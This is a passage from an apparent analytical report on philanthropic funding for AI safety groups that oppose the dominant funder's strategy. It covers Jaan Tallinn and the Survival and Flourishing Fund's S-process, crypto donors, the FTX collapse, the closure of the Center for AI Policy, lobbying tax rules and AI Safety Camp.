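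Buterin gave to other organizations too, and being known to his circle seems to have helped. In a 2021 forum thread, *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell*, one participant wrote that several people from effective altruist and LessWrong investing groups had tried to reach him, directly and through people close to him. He donated less than two days after they began discussing it online, though the participant wasn't sure that they had influenced him. The thread also mentions $330 million to the Methuselah Foundation and the smaller gift to MIRI. These were all established organizations, and someone with only an idea for a group that the dominant funder might dislike would have had no organization for him to give to.

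FLI can now play a similar role for others, on a much smaller scale. Half of its 2024 spending, about $8 million, went to other organizations, and not all of that was for work on AI. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 were about 50 times as large.

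## Jaan Tallinn, the crypto donors and the supply of other patrons

An organization that loses the dominant funder usually turns to Jaan Tallinn next. In 2024 he gave more than six times the roughly $8 million that FLI passes on to other groups each year. He has helped fund MIRI, Lightcone and FLI. The field has few patrons like him, and most of them made their money in crypto, so another dissenter could not count on surviving as these three did.

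### Tallinn's money and priorities

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, helped build Skype. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, described him as the technology investor who had arguably done the most about that danger, though he is far less well known than Elon Musk. He holds a large amount of ether, the Ethereum network's currency, and invests in AI companies. He and Moskovitz joined Anthropic's first funding round.

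Tallinn describes his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. Critics object that this helps the companies he is afraid of, and he answers that prominent AI founders can easily raise money without him. He adds that his giving grows with his wealth, and that the field needs it most if AI advances quickly. He admits that investing signals approval and says this gave him pause at the time. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, so much of his wealth from these investments was not available to give away.

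In 2020 Jaan Tallinn published *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, which committed him to a level of giving for 2020 to 2024. According to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025), he promised 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether. In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, so he owed $42 million, and he gave $51 million plus $2 million for administration and software. Each $100 fall in the lowest price reduced his commitment by $2 million, about the yearly budget of a small policy group. He has kept giving since the pledge ended, but the formula no longer guarantees a minimum.

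Most of this money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began in 2019 with about $2 million that Tallinn had given to another nonprofit. The totals below come from SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* for 2020 to 2024, its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), and the grant list on its home page. The split for 2026 is based on the assumption that the amounts on that list are in the same order as the donors' names.

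| Year | SFF total | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $5.4M | Mostly Tallinn; $0.5M from Jed McCaleb |
| 2021 | $19.4M | Mostly Tallinn; $0.5M from McCaleb |
| 2022 | $18.1M | Tallinn |
| 2023 | $42.3M | Mostly Tallinn; $1.5M from FLI |
| 2024 | About $40.6M | Mostly Tallinn; $1M from FLI |
| 2025 | $34.9M | Tallinn |
| 2026, main round | $63.6M | Tallinn about $34M; Moskovitz about $29M |

Tallinn publishes his priorities for each round, and many of them are restrictions on AI, such as certification for data centers, speed limits on AI development, liability laws, labeling rules, committees with the power to veto a project, and a global off-switch. He also wants to pay for constructive work, such as AI that helps people think, healthcare technology and controls built into computer chips. He seeks the companies' cooperation too. In 2026 he offered at least $5 million towards a prize for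 getting leading AI companies to inspect each other for security risks.

### How the S-process divides money

A group applies to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) through a form that stays open all year. To be sure of a place in the next round, it needs an early award called a speculation grant. According to SFF's rules for 2026, Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks the people who approve these grants, and those people weigh SFF's mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own judgment. More than 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had received a speculation grant.

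The evaluators then score each application by estimating how much good the first dollar would do, how much money the group could use in total, and how fast the value of extra money falls in between. They discuss and revise their scores. The funder decides which evaluators to follow, and in what proportions, and software simulates the giving in small steps. At each step, money goes to the project the chosen evaluator values most, given what each project has already received. The "S" in "S-Process" stands for "Simulation", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

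In an invented example, funders A and B each have $400,000. A follows only evaluator X, and B follows only evaluator Y. The evaluators have scored the value of each further $100,000 to three projects.

| Project | Evaluator X | Evaluator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 5, 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| Policy group | 7, 5, 3, 1, 0 | 4, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Campaign to halt AI | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 7, 1, 0 |

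The funders take turns, $100,000 at a time, with A going first.

| Turn | Funder A pays | Funder B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research lab (10) | Campaign (9) |
| 2 | Research lab (8) | Campaign (8) |
| 3 | Policy group (7) | Campaign (7) |
| 4 | Research lab (6) | Policy group (2) |

The lab and the campaign get $300,000 each, and the policy group gets $200,000. A panel that funded only what both evaluators liked would have given the campaign nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intends this result, and the design is good for unpopular groups. SFF's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone likes.

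A's giving also changes what B funds. If B had been the only funder, its last $100,000 would have gone to the lab, which Y scored at 5. Because A had already funded the lab, B's money went to the policy group instead. The amount a funder gives to a project is therefore a poor measure of how much the funder likes it.

The campaign depends entirely on B's choice of evaluator. If B had followed X as well, the lab would have received $500,000, the policy group $300,000 and the campaign nothing. In real rounds, less depends on a single choice, since a funder can spread money over several evaluators, and the 2026 main round had twelve. Funders can also make grants that the process did not endorse.

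### What a second funder prefers

Tallinn influences SFF's grants by writing the priorities, helping choose the people who approve early awards, and deciding which evaluators to follow. SFF says evaluators are free to support work outside his priorities and sometimes do. But a group that disagrees with the dominant funder still has to appeal to somebody whose judgment Tallinn trusts.

Groups that want governments to restrict AI have a good chance of getting SFF funding. In 2025, SFF recommended $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute, which polls the public and argues for regulation. In 2024, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was due $1.6 million from SFF's main round and got another $1 million from SFF's Initiative Committee, which picks grantees without taking applications.

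Tallinn also seems less worried than Moskovitz was in 2024 about whom his grants associate him with. SFF recommended $482,000 for Pronatalist.org in 2022, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* lists fertility, longevity and memetics (the study of how ideas spread) among the causes SFF funded. An applicant who had trouble with Good Ventures over an embarrassing guest list might do well with Tallinn.

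Tallinn is a poor fit for other kinds of dissent. Anyone who thinks safety donors shouldn't invest in AI companies disagrees with him as much as with Moskovitz. One critic told Tallinn in a forum discussion that his priorities were too soft on the companies, and suggested that he fund coalitions against new data centers. Tallinn agreed that his priorities needed updating and passed the criticism on to the people drafting the new version. Most funders' critics get a worse reception. Still, PauseAI, a protest group that campaigns for a pause, first appears on SFF's grant list in 2026. It may not have applied earlier, or the evaluators may have doubted its work.

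Tallinn has called SFF's money "ridiculously contested". Since 2025, SFF has offered some of it as matching pledges, which pay out only as a group raises money from others. The pledges are meant to make grantees less dependent on SFF, but they help most the groups that have many supporters. All of the $1.6 million SFF offered MIRI in 2025 was a matching pledge. MIRI, which had a bestselling book, could collect it.

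The process also disadvantages little-known groups, because evaluators who are short of time will probably favor the groups they already know. SFF expects each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on a round, and in 2026 the evaluators faced more than 200 applications, which leaves less than nine minutes for each. At least one evaluator, though, has consistently worked more than the expected hours, sometimes several times more.

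### The crypto donors

Most of the other patrons who have paid for dissent, or might have, also made their money in cryptocurrency, including Buterin and MIRI's anonymous investor. Jed McCaleb, who created the Mt. Gox exchange and co-founded Ripple and Stellar, gave about $250,000 through SFF in each of four rounds in 2020 and 2021. Some of that money went to MIRI and LessWrong, and he hasn't appeared on SFF's list since. Ben Delo's planned partnership with Open Philanthropy came to nothing. The largest of these donors was Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the exchange FTX.

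The crypto donors' one-off gifts follow token prices closely. Buterin's gifts to FLI and MIRI and the anonymous investor's $15.6 million all came in May 2021, when ether first passed $4,000. Ether fell below $1,000 in June 2022, and no similar wave of gifts followed. Groups that started in 2022 had therefore missed the boom, regardless of the merits of their ideas.

Regular giving is steadier. SFF's total fell only slightly between 2021 and 2022, and it more than doubled in 2023, when ether was still far below its peak. Tallinn's formula may have helped, because a promise based on the lowest price of the year doesn't grow in a boom and so falls less afterwards. But he has said that crypto prices and shares he can't sell limit what he gives.

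Having several patrons protects a dissenter less if they all hold ether, because they may all run short of money at once, which rarely happens to patrons with unrelated fortunes.

### November 2022

In 2022 the field seemed to have several independent sources of money. Open Philanthropy was the largest, and Tallinn was giving about $18 million a year through SFF. FTX's Future Fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and had committed more than that by the summer. A founder who feared Open Philanthropy's disapproval could reasonably expect to have two other funders to apply to.

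FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, and many grantees never received what the fund had promised them. Some that had received money, including Lightcone, later faced claims from the bankruptcy estate. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year after the filing. Tallinn is the only donor on SFF's list for 2022.

Moskovitz later blamed some of Habryka's delay in finding other donors on the false hopes FTX had raised. This makes sense, because building a system to attract new funders seems much less urgent when one has just arrived with $100 million. By the time the need was obvious, the field had lost two or three years.

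The sources of money were also less separate than they looked. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried all invested in Anthropic, and FTX alone bought about $500 million of Anthropic's shares. A group that criticized Anthropic would have had to ask three of the company's investors for support.

### Who could pay $2 million a year

A policy group with about ten staff might cost $2 million a year. Going by size alone, at least nine patrons other than Moskovitz and Tuna could pay for it.

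| Patron | Giving on record | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $51M in 2024 | Restrictions on AI, safety research, the rationality community |
| FLI | About $8M to other groups in 2024 | AI policy, nuclear risk, biodiversity |
| Vitalik Buterin | Hundreds of millions in 2021 | MIRI and FLI in 2021; now wary of AI advocacy |
| MIRI's anonymous investor | Up to $2.5M a year to MIRI, 2021–2024 | MIRI |
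| Longview's donors | About $60M in 2025 | Depends on the donor |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30M in 2025 | AI misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Schmidt Sciences | About $10M in 2025 | Mainly academic research |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $10M a year | Urgent gaps |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250M expected in 2026 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |

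McCaleb is probably rich enough to join them, but his SFF grants were too small to count.

Only the first four have clearly funded a dissenting organization on this scale. Most of them are of little use to a new founder, because Buterin now objects to large-scale AI advocacy, nobody can apply to an anonymous investor, and a $2 million grant would be a quarter of what FLI gives to other groups.

The remaining donor, Jaan Tallinn, has given on this scale through SFF, which recommended $2.1 million for Lightcone over two rounds in 2023. But grants of this size are rare. In the 2025 round, only the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, reached $2 million, and a quarter of its money depended on raising funds elsewhere. Most groups SFF funds get a few hundred thousand dollars and need other donors for the rest of their budgets.

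Some of those other donors have relied on Tallinn too. According to SFF's list, he has supported the Long-Term Future Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, Manifund and Longview, which advise donors or pass on money. He was also the largest funder in 2023 of Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka designed to bring in donors besides him. Treating these as separate patrons therefore counts part of Tallinn's money twice.

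### The weirder work

Habryka argued in the 2024 discussion that Buterin, McCaleb and Tallinn had all come to the field through its "weirder" work, meaning the part that Good Ventures was leaving. If he is right, patrons for dissent come mostly from one community, and a funder that stops supporting that community may reduce the number of future patrons.

Tallinn's history fits the claim. Tallinn (2025) recalled that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more in Oxford, and that he found his collaborators there. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2018), interviewer Nathan Labenz remembered meeting him about eight years earlier, when Tallinn spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI ran under its former name. McCaleb's grants to LessWrong and MIRI also fit. The evidence for Buterin is thinner,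 since a gift to MIRI doesn't show how he heard of it.

The same people appear among the evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of the twelve, including Labenz and two leaders of MIRI, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares. SFF's recusal rules presumably kept Bourgon and Soares out of the decision on MIRI's matching pledge. The others named include several academics and AI ethicists, whom SFF recruited for separate tracks on fairness and freedom, so the group is broader than Habryka's description suggests.

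This community has been generous to dissenters that belong to it, such as MIRI and Lightcone. A trade union or church group that opposed the dominant funder's strategy would have no such connection. But the crypto donors may have supported odd ideas just because people who bought ether early tend to like them. In that case, the community mattered mainly as a place where donors could find such ideas.

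### New money in 2026

SFF expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round but distributed $63.6 million. Most of the excess came from Moskovitz, who co-funded about 70 of the roughly 115 grants and contributed about $29 million, or 46% of the total.

Moskovitz's largest grant in the round was about $3 million for Lightcone, which Good Ventures had excluded in 2024. He also gave $480,000 to PauseAI's global organization, alongside Tallinn's $1 million, and $785,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank. All three belong to categories that critics said he would not fund. This is good evidence that his refusals were not permanent and that he will fund some open dissent when other people choose the grants.

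It also changes what SFF can offer as an alternative to Moskovitz. In 2025, Tallinn gave Lightcone up to $1.3 million through SFF. In 2026 he gave at most $671,000, and Moskovitz provided 82% of the total. Tallinn's support for Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI behavior to the public and policymakers, fell from up to $1.1 million to $482,000, while Moskovitz gave $1.36 million. Both groups have much more money than before, but most of what they get through SFF now comes from Moskovitz. If he left again, Tallinn might return to his earlier level of support, but neither group can be sure of it.

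The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made small grants to individuals and new projects since 2017, announced in 2026 that it would close. Its managers had other work they thought more useful, and some of the grants they most wanted to make, such as those close to political advocacy, created legal or reputational risk for the charity that hosted the fund. Its outgoing head admitted that he had gradually adjusted what he was willing to consider to fit the host's limits, though he thought the host was being reasonable. This is anticipatory adaptation by a grantmaker in response to its host, not the dominant funder. The fund's successor under the same host, the Transformative AI Fund, will also support early projects.

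The managers planned to distribute up to three quarters of the remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, the platform that Habryka started in 2026. It uses the S-process, is meant to run a round about every three months, and is open to individuals, companies and groups that lobby. Anyone who gives at least $100,000 a year can join as a funder and bring their own evaluators. Habryka planned to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with recommendations due around 23 October.

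The platform's rules suit dissenters. Evaluators don't have to look at every application, and a project needs only one evaluator to persuade one funder. The platform is newer than its named funders, who include Tallinn, Moskovitz and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which Tallinn has supported. Several anonymous donors also joined, and they are the ones who could be new independent patrons.

### Would AI fortunes pay to stop AI?

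The next patrons will probably be people who work at AI companies. In 2026 grantmakers were already planning for billions of dollars in donations from AI company staff, many of whom would be able to sell shares once Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Holders of OpenAI shares have also had rounds in which they could donate them, and *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025) is one person's attempt to decide whether to take part in one.

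Moskovitz and Tallinn are the best evidence that people with a stake in an AI company will fund its opponents. Both own shares in Anthropic, and both funded PauseAI in 2026. But they were rich before they invested, and neither works there. Employees have usually accepted the argument that it is better for a careful company to build powerful AI than to leave it to others. People campaigning for a halt reject that argument, and an employee who donated to them would be paying them to oppose colleagues. Employees who came to agree with the campaign may already have resigned, though many would have kept their shares.

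When AI companies give money together, they fund safer development. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in late 2023 with several philanthropists, including Tallinn. The fund supports research and independent testing of models. The OpenAI Foundation has similar priorities, and an OpenAI co-founder runs its AI work. Neither would plausibly fund a proposal to shut the companies down.

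Individual employees could still matter, because a dissenter needs only a few of them. For dissent, the number of people making separate decisions matters more than the total amount they give. If 300 people each gave away $1 million and 99% of them would never support a halt, the other three could still fund a $2 million group. A single donor with the whole $300 million and the average opinion of the 300 would give that group nothing.

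However, new donors may not decide independently. Most are busy, know little about grantmaking and will ask for advice, much of which comes from Coefficient Giving, Longview and a few others. If most of the 300 follow the same two or three advisers, those advisers will largely decide whether a founder gets funded. The three sympathetic donors could also be hard to find, since an employee who wants to fund a campaign against their employer has good reason not to announce it.

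## The Center for AI Policy: an organization that closed

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, received some money from Tallinn but still closed in mid-2025, two years after it started.

### A lobbying group that talked about extinction

The Center for AI Policy launched in 2023 with a plan to write bills and lobby for them immediately. It contrasted itself with groups that develop ideas and build influence for later. It also planned to tell policymakers openly that it feared human extinction. Its founders thought governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, so they wanted the US government to have a "stop button". Their proposed law would have created a federal authority to license advanced AI systems, monitor the hardware they run on and shut down development in an emergency.

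The center didn't ask Congress to ban or pause AI. Jason Green-Lowe, who joined as legislative director and later ran the center, wrote that congressional staff met such proposals with blank stares and quickly ended the meeting. In April 2025 he revised the center's draft bill to suit Republicans. Private auditors would now do most of the checking, and a small government office could block an AI system if the audit was inadequate. People who suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue.

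Open Philanthropy was not against regulation. One of its AI staff wrote that leading AI companies needed substantial guardrails and that Open Philanthropy's grantees regularly backed policies nearly all those companies opposed. The center departed from the funder's strategy by lobbying for a comprehensive law immediately and by citing the risk of human extinction as the reason.

### What it got done

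In two years, the center held 406 meetings with congressional staff, most of them in the second year. It ran eight briefings on Capitol Hill, which reached more than 150 staffers, and brought student groups to Congress to demonstrate AI risks. It did this with about six full-time staff on average.

Three congressional offices accepted the center's edits to draft bills. The edits would have strengthened a safety office, protected the financial independence of safety officials and given new powers to agencies able to use them. None of the three bills passed, but that Congress passed very little. The center wouldn't name the offices because doing so would breach Washington custom, so outsiders can't check its best evidence of influence.

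The center also publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have funded ways to check customers who order synthetic DNA.

Tristan Williams, a research fellow at the center, wrote after it closed that its staff didn't really know whether their work had made a difference. They were building relationships for when Congress decided to act, perhaps after an AI disaster. Two quiet years would look much the same whether the plan was good or bad, so the center was hard for any funder to judge.

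### Where the money came from

The center's first money came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, the 2023 round that Habryka designed and Tallinn mostly funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list of Lightspeed's grants doesn't name the center, but it includes $250,000 for a "Campaign for Responsible AI". This may be the same group, since the center called its draft law the Responsible AI Act, though nothing on the list confirms it.

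In 2024 the Center for AI Policy raised money easily. According to Green-Lowe, several donors wrote six-figure checks after half an hour on Zoom, and he spent about 80 hours recruiting each new employee but only about one hour raising the money for their salary. By January 2025 he had a team of ten.

In its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $288,000 of Tallinn's money for the Center for AI Policy, enough to cover about two months of the center's later budget. Tallinn was willing to fund lobbying, and that year he gave about nine times as much to the Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page also lists $300,000 from him for the AI Policy Institute in 2024, and nothing for the Center for AI Policy.

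In 2025 the center's funding dropped by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, JueYan Zhang and the blogger Scott Alexander all turned it down. In May, Green-Lowe appealed to the public for funding. The center needed at least $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left, so without new money it would have to shut down within 30 days.

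He listed five possible sources, but most of them couldn't pay in time. FLI would announce its grants in June, and SFF probably wouldn't pay until September or October. SFF had also said it would limit its grants to lobbying groups. Another foundation hadn't yet agreed to accept an application.

Green-Lowe had decided against a smaller team because two lobbyists were already covering all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. The decision may have been right for the mission, but the same cash could have supported a team of five for about twice as long. In June he announced that the center could no longer pay any staff and had stopped operating. He kept the corporation and its website, and said he would return if funding became available.

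### What the funders said

Few funders publicly explain why they reject an applicant, so most of what we know about their reasons comes from emails and conversations that Green-Lowe published. Before publishing, he gave the five largest institutional funders a chance to correct his draft.

| Funder | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | The center fell short of an "especially high bar" for lobbying groups |
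| Longview | AI policy had more promising opportunities than its donors could fund |
| SFF's evaluators | Better policy groups had used up the money; one evaluator deferred to contacts in Washington |
| Long-Term Future Fund | A form letter in 2024; later, individual managers' doubts |
| Macroscopic Ventures | No reason, except that it had consulted its advisers |

Open Philanthropy's email is the most detailed. The foundation's staff thought highly of the center's policy ideas, but thought they suited an ordinary charity better than a lobbying group. They doubted the center's "political aptitudes" and found its lobbying record better than they had first thought, but still too weak. They also wrote that lobbying groups involve "heightened sensitivities" and get worse tax treatment, which makes money for them scarce. "Sensitivities" could mean legal caution or a donor's dislike of controversy.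 The staff therefore gave a judgment of quality, a legal obstacle and possibly a preference about strategy, without saying how much each mattered.

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had different worries. One, who had worked at the center until February 2024, told Green-Lowe that he found political advocacy unpromising in general. Another thought the center was blurring the danger of unreliable AI with the danger of AI that wipes out humanity, and feared that it would give up honesty to gain influence. Green-Lowe sent him three articles in which the center wrote plainly about extinction, but the manager didn't respond. This manager thought the center wasn't blunt enough, which fits poorly with the idea that funders were punishing it for bluntness.

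Green-Lowe blamed the way funders make decisions. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homeless services, in which every applicant could see how many points each achievement was worth. One AI safety grantmaker objected that groups would chase the points, for instance by holding useless meetings. Green-Lowe answered that funders could score the quality of meetings too, and could overrule the total if they explained why. Published scores would also help outsiders see whether a funder had objected to a group's work or to its aims, although a funder could still adjust the scores to hide its real reason.

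### One refusal or eight

When Green-Lowe made his appeal, one forum reader said he would hesitate to fund a group that every major funder had turned down, because funders usually know more than small donors and have good reasons not to criticize a group in public. If the only obstacle had been that lobbying is awkward to fund, he would have expected somebody to say the work was good, as Open Philanthropy's Eli Rose had done for Lightcone. Another reader replied that the field can never have a diverse set of funders if everyone follows the large funders without knowing their reasons.

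The first reader's caution makes sense for any one donor, but the second reader described what happens when every donor is cautious. Some donors who turned down Green-Lowe said third parties had advised them against funding the center. If several donors asked the same few people, the eight refusals may have reflected only two or three opinions. Open Philanthropy also tells some smaller philanthropists about grants it recommends, though these donors have other advisers. An applicant it rejects may therefore lose more than one grant.

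Some donors made up their own minds. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, an independent donor listed the center among their top five candidates, along with MIRI, PauseAI US and Palisade Research. The donor had seen no sign that Open Philanthropy had explicitly blacklisted any strategy. Someone who had investigated Palisade for Open Philanthropy replied that the funder had recently recommended a grant to Palisade, so it was willing to support at least one of the five.

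### Why Williams changed his mind

Williams wrote the fullest account of the closure by someone who worked at the center. When he began writing, he thought funders were broadly opposed to advocacy. Several people who knew the funding world told him that the center's own shortcomings mattered more, and he came to believe that its mistakes had played a larger part than he had thought.

People most often mentioned that the center had hired too fast. It had employees in roles that didn't suit them, and it lacked technical expertise. Restructuring only partly helped. Its staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding team members left early. Williams said he wouldn't blame a funder for counting the departures against the center.

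Williams quotes one person who said they left because they were pessimistic about passing major laws in the next few years, had little enthusiasm for the team, and were a poor personal fit for advocacy. Thomas Larsen, the center's co-founder and first chief executive, left in spring 2024 for similar reasons, according to Green-Lowe. Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, and doubted the center could succeed in the short time he thought was left before superintelligence. A forum commenter guessed that donors had trusted Larsen personally and lost interest when he left, and Green-Lowe agreed that this was a large part of the explanation. The dates are consistent with this, since donors who gave for a year in 2024 would have faced their next decision in 2025.

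Williams's change of mind deserves some weight, because a former employee has a strong motive to blame the funders. But he hadn't been much involved in fundraising, and the people who persuaded him had inside knowledge of the funding world, so some of them may have been defending their own or their colleagues' decisions.

He also thought funders set standards for advocacy that very few groups could meet. They expected outstanding leaders and staff with long experience of AI safety or Congress. Some worried that a weak group would use up the time congressional staff have for the subject. Williams thought this was mostly wrong, since a staffer who becomes interested in AI risk will probably take more meetings about it. He took more seriously the fear that advocacy could turn AI safety into a partisan cause or lock in a bad law, but he answered that AI would enter politics whether or not careful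 advocates took part, so funders should accept more risk than they do.

A high bar for funding can also persist because would-be advocates need a track record to get funding and need funding to build a track record. One of Williams's reviewers pointed out this problem, and others told him that the field was short of trustworthy advocates rather than money.

### Where the 3% comes from

Williams wrote that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy, mainly lobbying. This excludes public communication and research that argues for a policy. He looked through funders' published grants and estimated, without a full calculation, that less than 2% went to advocacy. He thought the true share was higher, because funders may not publish political grants and the lists leave out individual donors. He was 90% confident that it lay between 1% and 15%. An unnamed person who knew the field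 guessed 1% to 10%, with 2.5% most likely. Williams applied the 2.5% to a guess of $800 million for the field's yearly spending and got $20 million for advocacy.

So the 3% is an informed guess, and his range goes up to five times that. The total may also be too large, since the estimates for 2025 grants add up to about $554 million. At 2.5%, about $14 million of that would go to lobbying.

Two other numbers suggest that the share was higher than 3%. Williams estimated that the field had 13 researchers for every advocate, which would make advocates about 7% of the two groups combined. They would receive only 2.5% of the money if they cost much less than researchers, which is possible because technical research also needs computing power. In 2024, Tallinn gave the Action Fund and the center together about $2.9 million, or 7% of SFF's total for the year.

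Even the right figure wouldn't show that funders are biased, because lobbying might deserve a small share of the funding or good applicants might be rare. Williams has better evidence of bias in the makeup of the grantmaking teams. Researchers outnumber people with advocacy experience on those teams by about four to one in Green-Lowe's count, and people tend to fund work they know how to judge.

### Why lobbying groups are hard to fund

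Under US law, an ordinary charity, or 501(c)(3) organization, can lobby only within limits, roughly a fifth of its spending if it is small. A group that wants to lobby more can register under section 501(c)(4), as the center did. Such a group pays no tax on donations, but its donors can't deduct their gifts.

A donor who pays 37% tax on the top part of their income can give a charity $1.6 million at an after-tax cost of about $1 million. Giving the center the same amount would have cost the full $1.6 million.

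Foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching programs often can't support a 501(c)(4) group either. A private foundation can legally give to one for a charitable purpose, though this takes extra paperwork, and it pays a penalty tax on money earmarked for lobbying. Williams estimated that these restrictions exclude about 38% of American giving: 19% from foundations, 18% from donor-advised funds and less than 1% from company matching. He called the estimate very rough and hadn't confirmed the rules for donor-advised funds.

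This matters particularly with the dominant funder, since Moskovitz and Tuna keep most of their charitable money in a foundation and donor-advised funds. Their advisers also have an action fund that can pay for lobbying. According to Williams, Open Philanthropy had made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group with both a charity and a lobbying arm. The law therefore didn't prevent Open Philanthropy from funding lobbying, but it did leave the center competing for a smaller pool of money.

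A group can avoid much of the problem by setting up a charity alongside its lobbying organization, so that tax-deductible gifts pay for research and education. The center was setting one up in 2025, and a private donor had pledged money for it. But the tax authority's approval was delayed indefinitely, and the center closed before receiving it.

### Quality or strategy

The closure shows that partial support from a patron isn't enough. Tallinn's $288,000 was 18% of what the center needed for a year, and no wealthy donor was willing to cover most of the rest. MIRI and FLI had several years of funding in hand when they escalated, and Lightcone had thousands of loyal readers and a campus.

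The closure is weaker evidence that the dominant funder punishes dissent. Open Philanthropy could have saved the center, but there is no record that it ever funded the center. The center ran out of money because donors who gave in 2024 didn't give again. Some of them may have been following Open Philanthropy's opinion, but that opinion hadn't stopped them from giving in 2024.

Open Philanthropy was also still funding a lobbying group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Other donors funded political work too, including the campaign that stopped a moratorium on state AI laws, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. This makes it more plausible that funders turned the Center down because of the quality of its work.

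But the lobbying groups that did well asked for more modest policies. Green-Lowe described Americans for Responsible Innovation as working on moderate bills, such as more money for the government's standards institute. Williams noticed that other advocacy groups had started without obvious money trouble and took this as a sign that the center's problems were its own. But he also said that none of them campaigned as openly on catastrophic risk or pushed for such strong laws. The groups differed from the center in both quality and message, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered to donors.

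A funder with no discomfort about extinction could also have rejected the center's strategy because it was unlikely to work. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes Representative Jay Obernolte, who calls licenses for frontier AI "the wrong path" and says his colleagues were becoming more skeptical too. The center's move from licenses to private audits suggests that it had noticed this skepticism.

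We could tell these explanations apart only by comparing the center with a well-run group whose message was equally blunt, and no such group applied alongside it. Anyone thinking of founding one in 2025 saw that a lobbying group that talked about extinction had closed after eight refusals. They couldn't have learned from the emails whether better hiring would have been enough.

### Who does its work now

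After the closure, Williams wrote that he knew of no advocacy group still developing a comprehensive law of this kind. He called for a successor, "CAIP 2.0", and packaged the center's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start one. Several people told him they would be excited to see it. One person who knew the field thought it would need a founder with a record of changing policy in Washington or shaping public debate, ideally with management experience.

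By 2026 far more money was going into AI politics. Public First Action, a bipartisan 501(c)(4) group that calls for AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight, says it has raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). That is about 50 times what the center needed for a year, so a lobbying group's tax status doesn't rule out large gifts. But $20 million of it came from Anthropic, which the center's proposed law would have regulated, and the group works mainly on elections, where it is tied to three political action committees that back Republicans, Democrats or both. It hasn't clearly taken over the center's job of drafting a strong law and telling congressional staff that the law is needed because of the risk of extinction.

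## Dissent without a wealthy patron

The Center for AI Policy needed $1.6 million a year, far more than ordinary supporters usually give to a little-known group. A much smaller organization might be able to oppose the dominant funder's strategy with gifts of a few hundred dollars each. The best-documented attempt is AI Safety Camp, an online program in which small teams, mostly newcomers to the field, spend about three months on a research or campaign project. Its tenth edition, in 2025, cost $189,000.

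### A camp with two streams

Linda Linsefors initiated the camp, which first ran in 2018. Remmelt Ellen helped launch it and has kept it going since. Ellen thinks nobody can make artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) safe, so he accepts only projects that aim to stop or restrict it. Linsefors thinks a solution is probably possible but that researchers need more time to find it. She accepted any project with a coherent plan and no large risk of harm. Each could admit projects without the other's agreement. About five of the 32 projects in 2025 were about stopping or pausing AI.

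Ellen also publicly criticized Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies, pointing to the $30 million it had given OpenAI. In comments on *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*, he gave three reasons why Open Philanthropy had not funded the camp. The camp didn't fit the funder's grant programs, so the organizers had hardly applied. He had heard that another training organization had to pick research topics that the funder's staff liked, and he and Linsefors were "not prepared to do that". He also guessed that his criticism hadn't helped.

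None of this shows that Open Philanthropy punished the camp. The story about the other organization is secondhand, and the only application Ellen mentions, from early 2023, was for money to cover funds the camp had received from FTX. But Ellen added that he wanted to word his critiques more carefully in future. This is a small case of anticipatory adaptation, by someone who describes his own criticism as "quite in your face". Linsefors then began preparing an application to one of Open Philanthropy's open calls. The organizers' list of income for the next edition includes nothing from Open Philanthropy.

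### Losing the other funders

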